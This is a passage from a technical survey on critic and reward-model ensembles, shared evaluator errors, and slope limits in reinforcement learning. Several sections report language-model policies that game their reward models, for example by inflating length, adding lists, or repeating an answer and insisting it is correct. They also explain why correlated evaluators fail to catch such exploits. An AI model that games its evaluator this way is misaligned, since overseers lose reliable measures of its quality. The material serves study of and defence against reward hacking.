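Suppose the true value rises with slope 1 along the first action component, and every critic has correctly learned the gradient (1, 0). The minimum over the critics then also rises with slope 1, and the actor improves. If training instead pushes the gradients apart until they point evenly in all directions, any small step away from the recorded action lowers some critic's score by nearly the length of the step. The minimum therefore falls in every direction, and the actor stays at the recorded action and misses the improvement. The temporal-difference loss counteracts this when the data contain several actions in similar states,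 so the result depends on the weight η.

An and colleagues varied η on the Hopper datasets with the ensemble fixed at 50 critics:

| Dataset | η = 0 | η = 1 | η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.3 | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 7.3 | 101.6 | 75.5 |
| Medium-replay | 100.9 | 101.0 | 20.6 |
| Full-replay | 105.6 | 105.4 | 106.3 |
| Expert | 2.3 | 110.1 | 109.9 |

The medium and expert results are the best evidence for diversification, because the penalty raised scores from almost nothing without adding critics. On medium-replay, the ensemble already did well without the penalty, and a large η ruined its score. On random data, every η tested lowered the score. Strong diversification did little harm on the full-replay and expert datasets, which contain many good actions for the policy to stay close to.

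An and colleagues likewise conclude that too much diversification makes the policy overly conservative. They did not compare the critics' gradients with the true gradient, so the experiment doesn't show directly that the penalty made correct gradients wrong. They also chose η separately for each dataset in their main results, setting it to 0 for random data on Hopper and HalfCheetah. EDAC more strongly discourages the policy from leaving the data, but its penalty does not make the critics' average gradient more accurate.

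### Shared and independent targets

SAC-N and EDAC train every critic toward the same target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) argues that this discards information about uncertainty. If a robot must cross a stretch of floor with no data, the value of the state just before the stretch should be uncertain, because it depends on what happens there. But critics that all learn one shared target for that state will agree about it. The target may be low, but the critics' disagreement about the stretch does not carry back to earlier states.

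MSG gives each critic its own target, computed from that critic's own prediction for the next state, so differences between critics accumulate along the trajectory. The targets are not pessimistic. The actor maximizes m − κσ, where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the critics' predictions and κ is typically 4 or 8.

For infinitely wide networks, Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the penalty that each design produces. Let δ be the random errors that a critic makes when it extrapolates by one step, and let B be the matrix that carries those errors through later steps. The penalties are

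$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(B\delta)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2\big]}$$

With shared targets, the penalty can be negative because B may have negative entries. For example, if one row of B is (1, −2) and both one-step errors have standard deviation 1, the penalty is 1 − 2 = −1, which rewards uncertainty. With independent targets, the penalty is a standard deviation, so it can't be negative. In the same example, it is √5, or about 2.2, if the errors are uncorrelated.

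Of 1,000 simulations with linear critics and randomly generated data, 221 produced a reward of this kind for at least one action. Because the data were random, this rate is weak evidence of how often it happens with real robots. But in a one-dimensional example with a gap in the data, shared minimums gave a reasonable lower bound.

On D4RL's walking tasks, a shared minimum over 4 critics matched MSG, but with 64 critics its performance dropped significantly on 7 of 12 datasets. MSG's advantage was larger in mazes, where a four-legged robot must combine parts of different recorded paths to reach a goal. The shared minimum failed completely there with either 4 or 64 critics. MSG scored about 72 on each of the two datasets for the largest maze, where the best earlier method had scored 40 and 48.

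The walking results are hard to reconcile with SAC-N's success on Hopper using 500 critics and shared targets. The two papers used different training setups, and An and colleagues did not test the mazes, so it isn't clear how much shared targets contributed to the poor results.

Even with independent critics, MSG sometimes needed an additional CQL-style term that lowers the scores of the policy's own actions relative to recorded ones. This happened on narrow datasets and on tasks such as Hopper, where small deviations can be harmful. If the data contain only expert behaviour, the critics have no examples of bad actions from which to predict how much such actions reduce the return.

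Separate networks also require more computation. Training with 64 of them ran at about a ninth of the speed of training with one. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs that reduce the computation by having the ensemble members share most of their weights. These did well on the walking tasks but failed on the mazes under most settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes another ensemble meant to need less computation, again using the minimum as an approximate lower confidence bound.

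### Choosing the size and shape of the penalty

Disagreement has no natural scale, so a standard deviation of 0.5 may be large on one task and trivial on another. Upadhyay's method, UNIQ, divides the disagreement by a high quantile of the temporal-difference error on held-out data. Without this step, the score on Hopper's medium-replay data fell from 59.3 to 16.1. The size of the effect is uncertain, because that test used a single run and the full method averaged 101.6 on the same dataset in the main results, not 59.3. Across nine datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, behind EDAC's 92.9.

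Even a well-calibrated bound becomes less reliable when a search selects the action. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that computes its own uncertainty, as its critic. With κ = 3, the expected return of any one action chosen in advance exceeds the bound with probability 99.87%. But the controller takes the action with the highest bound among several hundred, and the paper notes that the guarantee does not cover this choice. If 300 bounds each had an independent 0.13% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be about a third. *GEM* (2026), which also chooses among candidate actions, recommends a lower confidence bound because taking the maximum over more candidates magnifies noise in the scores.

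A further problem with SAC-N is that it takes the minimum separately for each action. Suppose one critic scores two actions at 10 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 10. Each action's minimum is 0, so a policy that chooses each action half the time also gets 0, even though both critics value that policy at 5. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a method called ERSAC, which considers how scores for different actions vary together. One version values a policy with action probabilities π at

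$$\pi^{\mathsf T} m - \Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\,\pi}$$

where m now lists the average score of each action, Σ is the covariance of those scores across the ensemble, and Υ sets the pessimism. In the example, the uncertainty cancels and the policy gets 5. Chenreddy and Delage prove that SAC-N is the special case in which any combination of scores within each action's own range counts as plausible.

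Their comparison with SAC-N shows the largest gains when data are scarce. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, scores averaged over three kinds of dataset were as follows:

| Recorded steps | SAC-N | ERSAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 101 |
| 100,000 | 98 | 104 |

On the smallest datasets for RiverSwim, a simple navigation task, ERSAC scored 60 and SAC-N scored 47. On a machine-replacement task, SAC-N was slightly ahead at the middle dataset size, 97 to 95. The results suggest that ERSAC accounts for disagreement better than SAC-N, but they do not test an actor that follows a critic's action gradient, because all of these tasks have a small set of discrete actions.

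### Random pairs in online control

A strong penalty can hurt learning when the robot keeps collecting data. *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that taking the minimum over more than three critics on the simulated Ant robot made the predicted values far too low and learning unstable.

The REDQ algorithm trains ten critics. For each update, it picks two at random and uses the lower of their values in a target shared by all ten. The actor is trained to maximize the average value from all ten critics. REDQ also makes 20 critic updates for every step the robot takes, compared with one in standard SAC, so it learns more from the same experience.

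Chen and colleagues proved that, for critics stored in tables with independent errors that average zero, the target's expected bias depends on how many critics are drawn for the minimum, not on how many are trained. Drawing more critics lowers the bias, eventually below zero. Training more critics while drawing the same number makes their average less noisy without adding pessimism. If the minimum covers the whole ensemble, training more critics also lowers the bias.

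The REDQ paper measured both the critics' average error and how much the error varied across visited states and actions, and it treats the two as equally important. When SAC was given 20 updates per step, its errors became very uneven and it learned poorly on Ant and Humanoid. REDQ's errors stayed nearly uniform for most of training. This variation matters more to the actor's training than average bias does, but it still doesn't measure the accuracy of the action gradient, which depends on how the error changes between actions in a single state.

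Averaged over four robot tasks, REDQ performed 1.4 times as well as MBPO halfway through training and 1.1 times as well by the end. MBPO is a leading method that learns a model of the environment.

REDQ does not penalize its actor for disagreement among the critics, but averaging the critics can still improve the actor's gradient. If ten critics' gradients have independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is about 3.2 times smaller than that of a single critic. Averaging does not reduce an error that all ten share. A lower confidence bound does not remove it either, because a shared error causes no disagreement.

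## Errors that all members of an ensemble share

An ensemble helps less when its members share more of their error. Most of the evidence comes from language models, where the members are reward models or other models used as judges.

### What ten correlated members are worth

Let J evaluators score the same answer, and split the error of member j into two parts:

$$e_j = c + u_j$$

Here c is the shared error, the same for every member, and u_j is the individual error. Suppose the individual errors average zero, have equal variance, and are independent of each other and of c. Averaging the members leaves c alone and shrinks the rest:

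$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

If σ² is the variance of one member's whole error, then the correlation between two members' errors is ρ = Var(c)/σ². Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

The effective ensemble size J_eff is the number of independent members whose average would be as accurate as the ensemble's. Ten members whose errors have correlation ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent members. Averaging them makes the typical error 26% smaller than one member's, compared with 68% for ten independent members. Adding more members barely helps, because J_eff can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this example.

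| Correlation | 4 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of upper limit on the accuracy of combined experts. By its formula, if a single expert is right 84% of the time and the experts' errors have correlation 0.5, combining more of them can't raise accuracy above 92%.

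The same split applies to the gradient of the average score, in which the gradient of c remains at full strength.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

The expected variance of the members' scores for an answer depends only on the individual errors:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Two ensembles could each have ten members whose individual errors are independent and have variance 0.5, with the members of the second also sharing an error of variance 0.5. The average disagreement would be 0.45 in both, but the variance of the mean's error would be 0.05 in the first and 0.55 in the second.

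Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that no other calculation on the scores can do better. Write member j's score for answer a as

$$r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)$$

where q is the true quality and b_j is an offset that is constant for the prompt. Now choose any function h(a) that averages zero over the possible answers. Replacing q with q + h, and every e_j with e_j − h, leaves all the scores exactly as they were. The true quality and the shared error have both changed, so the scores can't determine either.

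Suppose three reward models score a plain answer 4, 5 and 6, and a bulleted version of it 7, 8 and 9. The bulleted version may be better by 3, or the two may be equally good and every model may add 3 for bullets. Telling which is true requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how its errors are structured. EDAC forces its critics' gradients apart, which creates disagreement but provides neither that evidence nor such an assumption.

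### What a search over many answers exploits

Variance describes the error on a typical answer, but best-of-n selection looks for the highest score. Afrin and Shihab call the number of answers K. They bound how far the ensemble's average score R overstates the quality of the answer it selects:

$$\mathbb{E}[R - q] \le \bar b + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The average offset b̄ adds the same amount to every answer's score, so it doesn't affect which answer is chosen. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the mean's error, σ²/J_eff.

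The proof starts from the fact that the selected answer's error can't exceed the largest error among the K answers. For any λ > 0, the expected largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2, which is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v). A similar argument shows that the selected answer is on average at most 2√(2v log K) worse than the best of the K.

The bound assumes that the errors average zero over the distribution the answers come from, and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The answers need not be independent. The search can also adapt as it goes, provided the same conditions hold for each new answer given everything found so far. A policy in training can break these conditions, because it moves toward answers with large positive errors.

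With σ = 1 and K = 100, the bound on overstatement, excluding the offset, is 3.03 for one model, 2.25 for ten models with correlation 0.5, and 0.96 for ten independent models. The bound grows slowly with K, but a larger search can still cancel the benefit of the correlated ensemble, whose bound returns to 3.03 when K reaches about 4,300.

A small calculation shows which errors survive. Suppose true quality, the shared error and each individual error are independent and normal, with variances 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and a system picks the best of 100 answers. The winning answer's score then exceeds the average score by the sum of these amounts:

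| Part of the score | One model | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.77 | 2.01 |
| Shared error | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| Individual errors | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The ensemble picks better answers and nearly eliminates the errors specific to individual members. But it also selects slightly more strongly for the shared error, because less noise affects the choice. The shared error accounts for about 91% of the remaining overstatement. More search never lowers true quality in this simple model, but it can in other cases, when the shared error grows on unusual answers or raises the scores of answers with harmful features.

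### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles with a simulated human in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, which stood in for the intended objective. This model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

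"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With reward models of 44 million parameters and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, best-of-n selection with an ensemble scored about 30% higher on the gold reward than the average single model, and about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Of the three methods, only the mean eventually overoptimized with noisy labels.

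Overoptimization was harder to control in reinforcement learning with PPO. Using the ensemble's minimum or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization, but did not stop it until the researchers added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which did reduce performance.

Label noise evidently produced large errors that differed between members. The members disagreed much more from the start, and their disagreement grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, compared with 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. Conservative scoring works well against errors of this kind, and fine-tuning five copies of an existing model takes far less compute than pretraining a larger one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a reward model carry over to the gold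 reward if the two are close on the original model's answers, and derives how fast an ensemble's average converges. Averaging can bring the ensemble closer to the gold reward, but it cannot remove the error that all members share.

These experiments left out an important source of shared error, which is bias in the labels. The gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so its biases counted as correct. If human annotators slightly favour long answers, every reward model trained on their choices can learn to overrate length, and an experiment of this kind would not detect this error.

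### Pretraining seeds, and exploits that every member rewarded

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

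The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to the training data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, and gave too high a score to the summaries the others picked.

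In best-of-n selection on the same task, the summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and one of five models with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. How the scores were combined mattered less than which seeds varied, and the plain mean was usually the best method or close to it.

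These win rates come from a still larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data, as a second judge. Its ratings showed more overoptimization in the reinforcement-learning runs than the T5 model's did. A judge outside the ensemble can therefore also miss an exploit if it learned from the same data.

Some exploits raised the score of every member. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. The Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did their overlap with the source text. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained against the individual members changed in the same ways.

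Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples but underestimate it far from that boundary. For example, annotators slightly preferred longer summaries. Every reward model learned this preference and extended it to lengths that the data did not contain, so there was no reason for their scores to differ.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

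An ordinary ensemble has to run every member on every answer. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoided this by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network. This works only if the models come from the same pretrained network, because fine-tuning then keeps them close enough for a point between them to work as well. Networks trained separately from scratch don't have this property, so weight averaging rules out the different pretraining runs that helped most in *Helping or Herding?*

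Averaging weights also changes how much each feature counts. In a simplified two-layer model with unlimited fine-tuning runs, suppose each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores multiplies the feature's contribution by p, but averaging the weights multiplies it by p², because the feature has to be present in both layers. A quirk that half the runs learn is therefore scaled by 0.5 when scores are averaged and by 0.25 when weights are averaged. A feature that every run learns keeps its full contribution under both methods.

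An experiment with 25% of the labels flipped fits this account: the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged scores, and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. Ramé and colleagues argue that the features common to all runs are the ones that generalize. That may often be true, but a bias toward lists or long summaries can also appear in every run, and weight averaging preserves it.

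In reinforcement learning, a policy trained on the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on a single reward model. The same large language model labelled the training data and judged these comparisons, so they could not reveal errors caused by its biases. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that this is because the four extra models were less accurate.

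A newer method, *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026), has the same limitation. It trains one reward model with eight parallel sub-networks in its layers and then merges the sub-networks. In PPO training on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the better versions generally scored higher on the gold reward than seed ensembles and weight averaging, but their gold reward still declined after its peak.

### Whether different model families make different mistakes

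Models from different companies also share errors, although combining them seems a more promising source of diversity than changing seeds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models agreed more when they shared a developer or an architecture, but more accurate models also agreed more, even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as capability increases, and its preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to reverse this trend.

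In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the effective-size formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators was treated as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. On a preference task closer to reward modelling, the nine were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges.

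Afrin and Shihab obtained a similar result for reward models. An ensemble of four models from three families had an effective size of about 1.5 independent models. When the ensemble chose among 32 answers, it overstated quality by 33% to 46% less than a single model did, but the gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one was only 10% to 16% smaller. They measured errors against another reward model's scores, and noise in those scores is indistinguishable from an error that all four models share, so the true effective size may be higher.

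Language models' errors are almost as correlated between families as within them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found average error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixed set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder set. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no detectable difference between within-family and between-family correlations among 15 small models making numerical estimates. Chen's results do favour diversity when it is measured directly, because among combinations of similar quality, those with less correlated errors did better.

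Ensemble members can all be wrong at once even when the correlation between their errors is low. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. If either none or exactly two are wrong on each question, they never all fail together. If instead either one or all three are wrong, they all fail on a quarter of the questions. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases. Chen proved this limitation in general and measured it on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems.

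*HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and one designed to exploit the evaluator. The models preferred the good answer 68% to 84% of the time on average and had different weaknesses, which an ensemble depends on. But on an attack called hedge stripping, one model chose correctly only 21% of the time and another only 40%, both worse than guessing, so an ensemble of those two would probably fail on this attack as well.

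### Evidence from outside the ensemble

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) compared a mixed ensemble with an outside check. They trained a small language model on school mathematics, using an evaluator's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and insist that it was the only logical conclusion.

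Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four evaluators from different families. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy found phrasings that most of the evaluators accepted. They then went back to a single evaluator and gave it the correct answers to some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of the problems and fell only slightly with answers to 1%. This is strong evidence for outside checks where answers are known, though it comes from one small model on one kind of task.

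Such checks are harder to obtain for open-ended writing. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures of quality can reveal the size of the shared error, provided the measures' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. They tried two reward models from different families as the measures. The rank correlation between the two was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so their rankings of the open-ended answers did not agree. On mathematics, where exact answers could serve as one of the measures, 80 pairs of answers were far too few for a useful guarantee, and Afrin and Shihab estimate that about 100,000 would be needed.

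## Limiting how steep an evaluator can be

A penalty on disagreement can't detect an error that every member of an ensemble shares. A limit on steepness also restricts shared errors, because it caps how much the score can rise over a small change to the input, whether or not the input has actually improved. Designers can build the limit into the network's weights, penalize steep gradients during training, or average the score over nearby inputs. These methods have improved several learning systems, but much of the gain seems to come from steadier training rather than from an evaluator that is harder to exploit.

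### How fast an error can grow

Let f be the intended objective and $\hat f$ the evaluator, with Lipschitz constants L and $\hat L$, and suppose the two agree at some input x₀. At an input x a distance d away, the evaluator has risen by at most $\hat L d$ and the objective has fallen by at most Ld:

$$\hat f(x) \le \hat f(x_0) + \hat L d, \qquad f(x) \ge f(x_0) - L d$$

Subtracting the second from the first limits the overstatement:

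$$\hat f(x) - f(x) \le (\hat L + L)\,d$$

If the evaluator already overrates x₀ by e, the limit rises by e. With both constants equal to 1, a design 0.1 away from an accurately scored one can be overrated by at most 0.2.

The limit does not constrain the gradient's direction. For example, the earlier objective f(x) = x and the evaluator 2 − x agree at x = 1, and the evaluator's Lipschitz constant is only 1. Climbing the evaluator from x = 1 to x = 0 raises the score to 2 but lowers the true value to 0. The evaluator then overstates the true value by 2, the most the bound allows.

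Making the evaluator flatter helps only up to a point. Even with $\hat L = 0$, the bound is still $Ld$, because a flat evaluator's score stays the same when the objective falls. An evaluator with $\hat L$ below $L$ also can't fit the objective where it is steepest. And $d$ can be large. Shifting each of 500,000 pixel values by 0.01 moves an image a distance of 7.1, so if $L$ and $\hat L$ are both 1, the overstatement could reach 14.

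### From layer norms to a limit on the network

Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a bias and applies an activation function. The matrix stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm and written ‖W‖. The bias cancels when two inputs are compared, and the common activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases a distance. Two inputs therefore move apart by a factor of at most ‖W‖ in each layer, and over the whole network these factors multiply:

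$$\hat L \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_n\|$$

Other activations multiply the product of the layer norms by their own Lipschitz constants, as *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) describes for critics. Five layers with norm 3 allow a slope of up to 243, while five with norm 1 allow at most 1. For a critic, this bound also limits the length of the action gradient that reaches the actor.

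Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Computing that value exactly at every training step would be slow, so the usual method is power iteration. It stores a vector u for each layer and updates it once per step:

$$v \leftarrow \frac{Wu}{\|Wu\|}, \qquad \rho \leftarrow \|W^{\mathsf T}v\|, \qquad u \leftarrow \frac{W^{\mathsf T}v}{\rho}$$

Each round multiplies the part of u along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. If the two largest values are 2 and 1, the part along the leading direction grows 4 times as much as the other in each round, and more than 1,000 times as much over five rounds. Weights change little between training steps, so one round per step is usually enough. The estimate ρ never exceeds the true norm, so a normalized layer can be slightly above its limit.

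The product of the layers' norms is often much larger than the network's real steepness. A ReLU network can compute |x|, whose slope never exceeds 1, by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Both of its layers have norm √2, so the product is 2. Normalizing both layers to norm 1 turns the output into |x|/2. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) cite earlier proofs that limiting every layer's norm to 1 narrows the range of functions a ReLU network can express. They also note that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so the loose product is often the only bound available.

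Lipschitz architectures are meant to keep the guarantee while excluding fewer functions. One design replaces ReLU with an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs. Such a network can compute |x| exactly with every layer at norm 1. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2. Some architectures limit the actor instead. LipsNet, which *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) lists among earlier methods, restricts how fast actions change with the state but doesn't limit the critic's steepness.

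### Gradient penalties

A gradient penalty adds a term to the critic's training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_a Q(s,a)\|^2$$

A gradient penalty works with any differentiable network, but it limits the slope only at the inputs sampled in training, so the critic can still be steep between them. A penalty measured at the crests of the earlier ripple, 0.01 sin(1000x), would have almost no slope to penalize.

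The penalty also flattens slopes that are correct. Suppose the data pull the critic toward a slope g with strength k, so that training minimizes k(s − g)² + λs². The result is

$$s = \frac{k}{k+\lambda}\,g$$

If k is the same in every direction, the gradient gets shorter but does not turn. If k varies, the gradient turns toward the directions that the data cover well. With λ = 1, for example, a slope that the data support strongly (k = 10) keeps 91% of its size, while a weakly supported one (k = 0.1) keeps 9%. This helps if the weakly supported slope was an artifact of interpolation, but hurts if it was real.

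### Gaussian smoothing as a filter

Gaussian smoothing replaces the score at x with its average over random shifts:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[f(x+\sigma w)\right]$$

where w is standard normal noise. For a ripple of frequency ω, expanding the sine and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sin\big(\omega(x+\sigma w)\big) = e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}\,\sin(\omega x)$$

because positive and negative shifts cancel in the other term. With ω = 1000 and σ = 0.003, the factor is e^(−4.5), or about 1.1%. The ripple's slope error falls from 10 to 0.11, so the smoothed slope stays between 0.89 and 1.11 and the climb reaches x = 1 without stopping at a crest. The earlier tilt of −2x stays the same, whatever the width of the noise. Between these extremes, the share of an error that survives depends on its width:

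| Distance between crests | Share left at σ = 0.003 |
|---|---|
| 0.0063 | 1.1% |
| 0.021 | 67% |
| 0.063 | 96% |
| 0.63 | over 99.9% |

The filter treats true features in the same way. If the intended objective has a narrow peak, smoothing flattens it along with the ripples.

If all scores lie between −B and B, smoothing also guarantees that the smoothed function's slope is at most 0.8B/σ everywhere. This guarantee holds for the exact average, but software has to estimate that average from a limited number of random shifts.

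| Method | Where the slope limit holds |
|---|---|
| Spectral normalization of every layer | everywhere, apart from small errors in the estimated norms |
| Spectral normalization of some layers | no limit on the whole network |
| Lipschitz architecture | everywhere |
| Gradient penalty | encouraged at sampled inputs only |
| Gaussian smoothing | everywhere, for bounded scores and an exact average |

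### One normalized layer on Atari games

Gogianu and colleagues tested spectral normalization on 54 Atari games with two agents, DQN and C51. Each agent uses a network that takes in the screen and outputs a value for each action, which is a button press. DQN predicts the average return of each action, and C51 predicts the whole distribution of returns. Both agents choose the action with the highest value, so they need no actor. The researchers normalized only the layer before the output, which has the most weights, and kept the settings tuned for the original agents. In the table, a score of 0 matches random play and 100 matches a human.

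| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 358 | 119 |
| DQN with one normalized layer | 720 | 178 |
| C51 | 779 | 182 |
| C51 with one normalized layer | 1,073 | 248 |
| Rainbow | 855 | 227 |

Rainbow adds several algorithmic improvements to C51, and a single normalized layer did better than all of them together.

Normalizing every layer made the agents perform worse. Gogianu and colleagues attribute this to the true values not being smooth. In Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way matters little when the ball is far away but loses the point when it is close, so nearly identical screens can have very different values. In a small test with a three-layer network, normalizing all the layers worked well again once each layer could have a norm above 1, but this looser limit required an extra setting for each layer and more computation.

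### Steadier training without a smoother critic

Spectral normalization may produce these gains by making the evaluator's errors harder to exploit or by keeping the evaluator's training stable. Gogianu and colleagues found strong evidence for the second explanation in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

The researchers trained 2,400 agents with twelve network sizes, and recorded the steepest gradient of the value with respect to the screen over 100,000 steps of play. If smoothness caused the gains, smoother networks should have scored higher. The rank correlation between steepness and score was −0.45 on Space Invaders, but only between −0.13 and −0.20 on the other three games. Networks with only some layers normalized can be steeper than plain ones, because the weights in the other layers can grow. They often were steeper, and still scored better. A gradient penalty, which targets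 steepness directly, usually lowered scores and at best made no difference, even after the researchers tried many penalty weights.

They then changed the optimizer and left the network itself alone. Adam, the optimizer they used, moves each weight by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, η is the learning rate, and ε is a small constant. In a normalized network, the gradients shrink by the product ρ of the normalized layers' norms. Dividing every gradient by ρ divides both m and √v by ρ, so the step becomes

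$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\rho\,\epsilon}$$

As the weights grow during training, ρ rises and the steps get smaller, mostly for weights with small gradients. At the study's setting of ε = 0.0003, raising ρ from 1 to 10 cuts the step to about a third for a weight with a typical gradient of 0.001, but by only 3% for one with a gradient of 0.1.

In an unnormalized network, either multiplying ε by ρ or dividing the gradients by ρ before Adam used them recovered the benefit of spectral normalization, though neither change limited the critic's steepness. Both worked even when ρ included all the hidden layers, whereas networks with spectral normalization on all the hidden layers failed to train.

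Normalizing one layer doubled DQN's mean Atari score with Adam but raised it only from 357 to 375 with RMSProp. Gogianu and colleagues don't explain this difference. A smoother value function should help with either optimizer, so the difference fits an effect on the optimizer better than an effect on the function.

Rosca reaches the same conclusion in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023), though she was one of Gogianu's co-authors. *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) adopts the same account of how the norm affects ε.

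Spectral normalization can also help a policy that learns from a critic's values without differentiating them. In *Effects of Spectral Normalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2022) trained teams of agents with PPO and normalized some or all of the critic's layers. In a simulated warehouse, normalizing the middle layer made learning slightly faster but barely changed the final result. In StarCraft battles with rewards only for kills, deaths and the final outcome, normalizing the last layer gave more wins and steadier results on some maps. But the version with the normalized last layer also rescaled the returns the critic learned from, and the version without spectral normalization did not, so the improvement may not be entirely due to spectral normalization.

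Jesson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU to the Rescue*, give a different theoretical reason to limit how steep a critic can be. Their actor learns only from actions that turned out better than the critic expected, and it doesn't follow the critic's gradient either. They proved that learning this way raises a lower bound on the sum of the policy's value and an extra term, whose size is at most proportional to the value function's Lipschitz constant.

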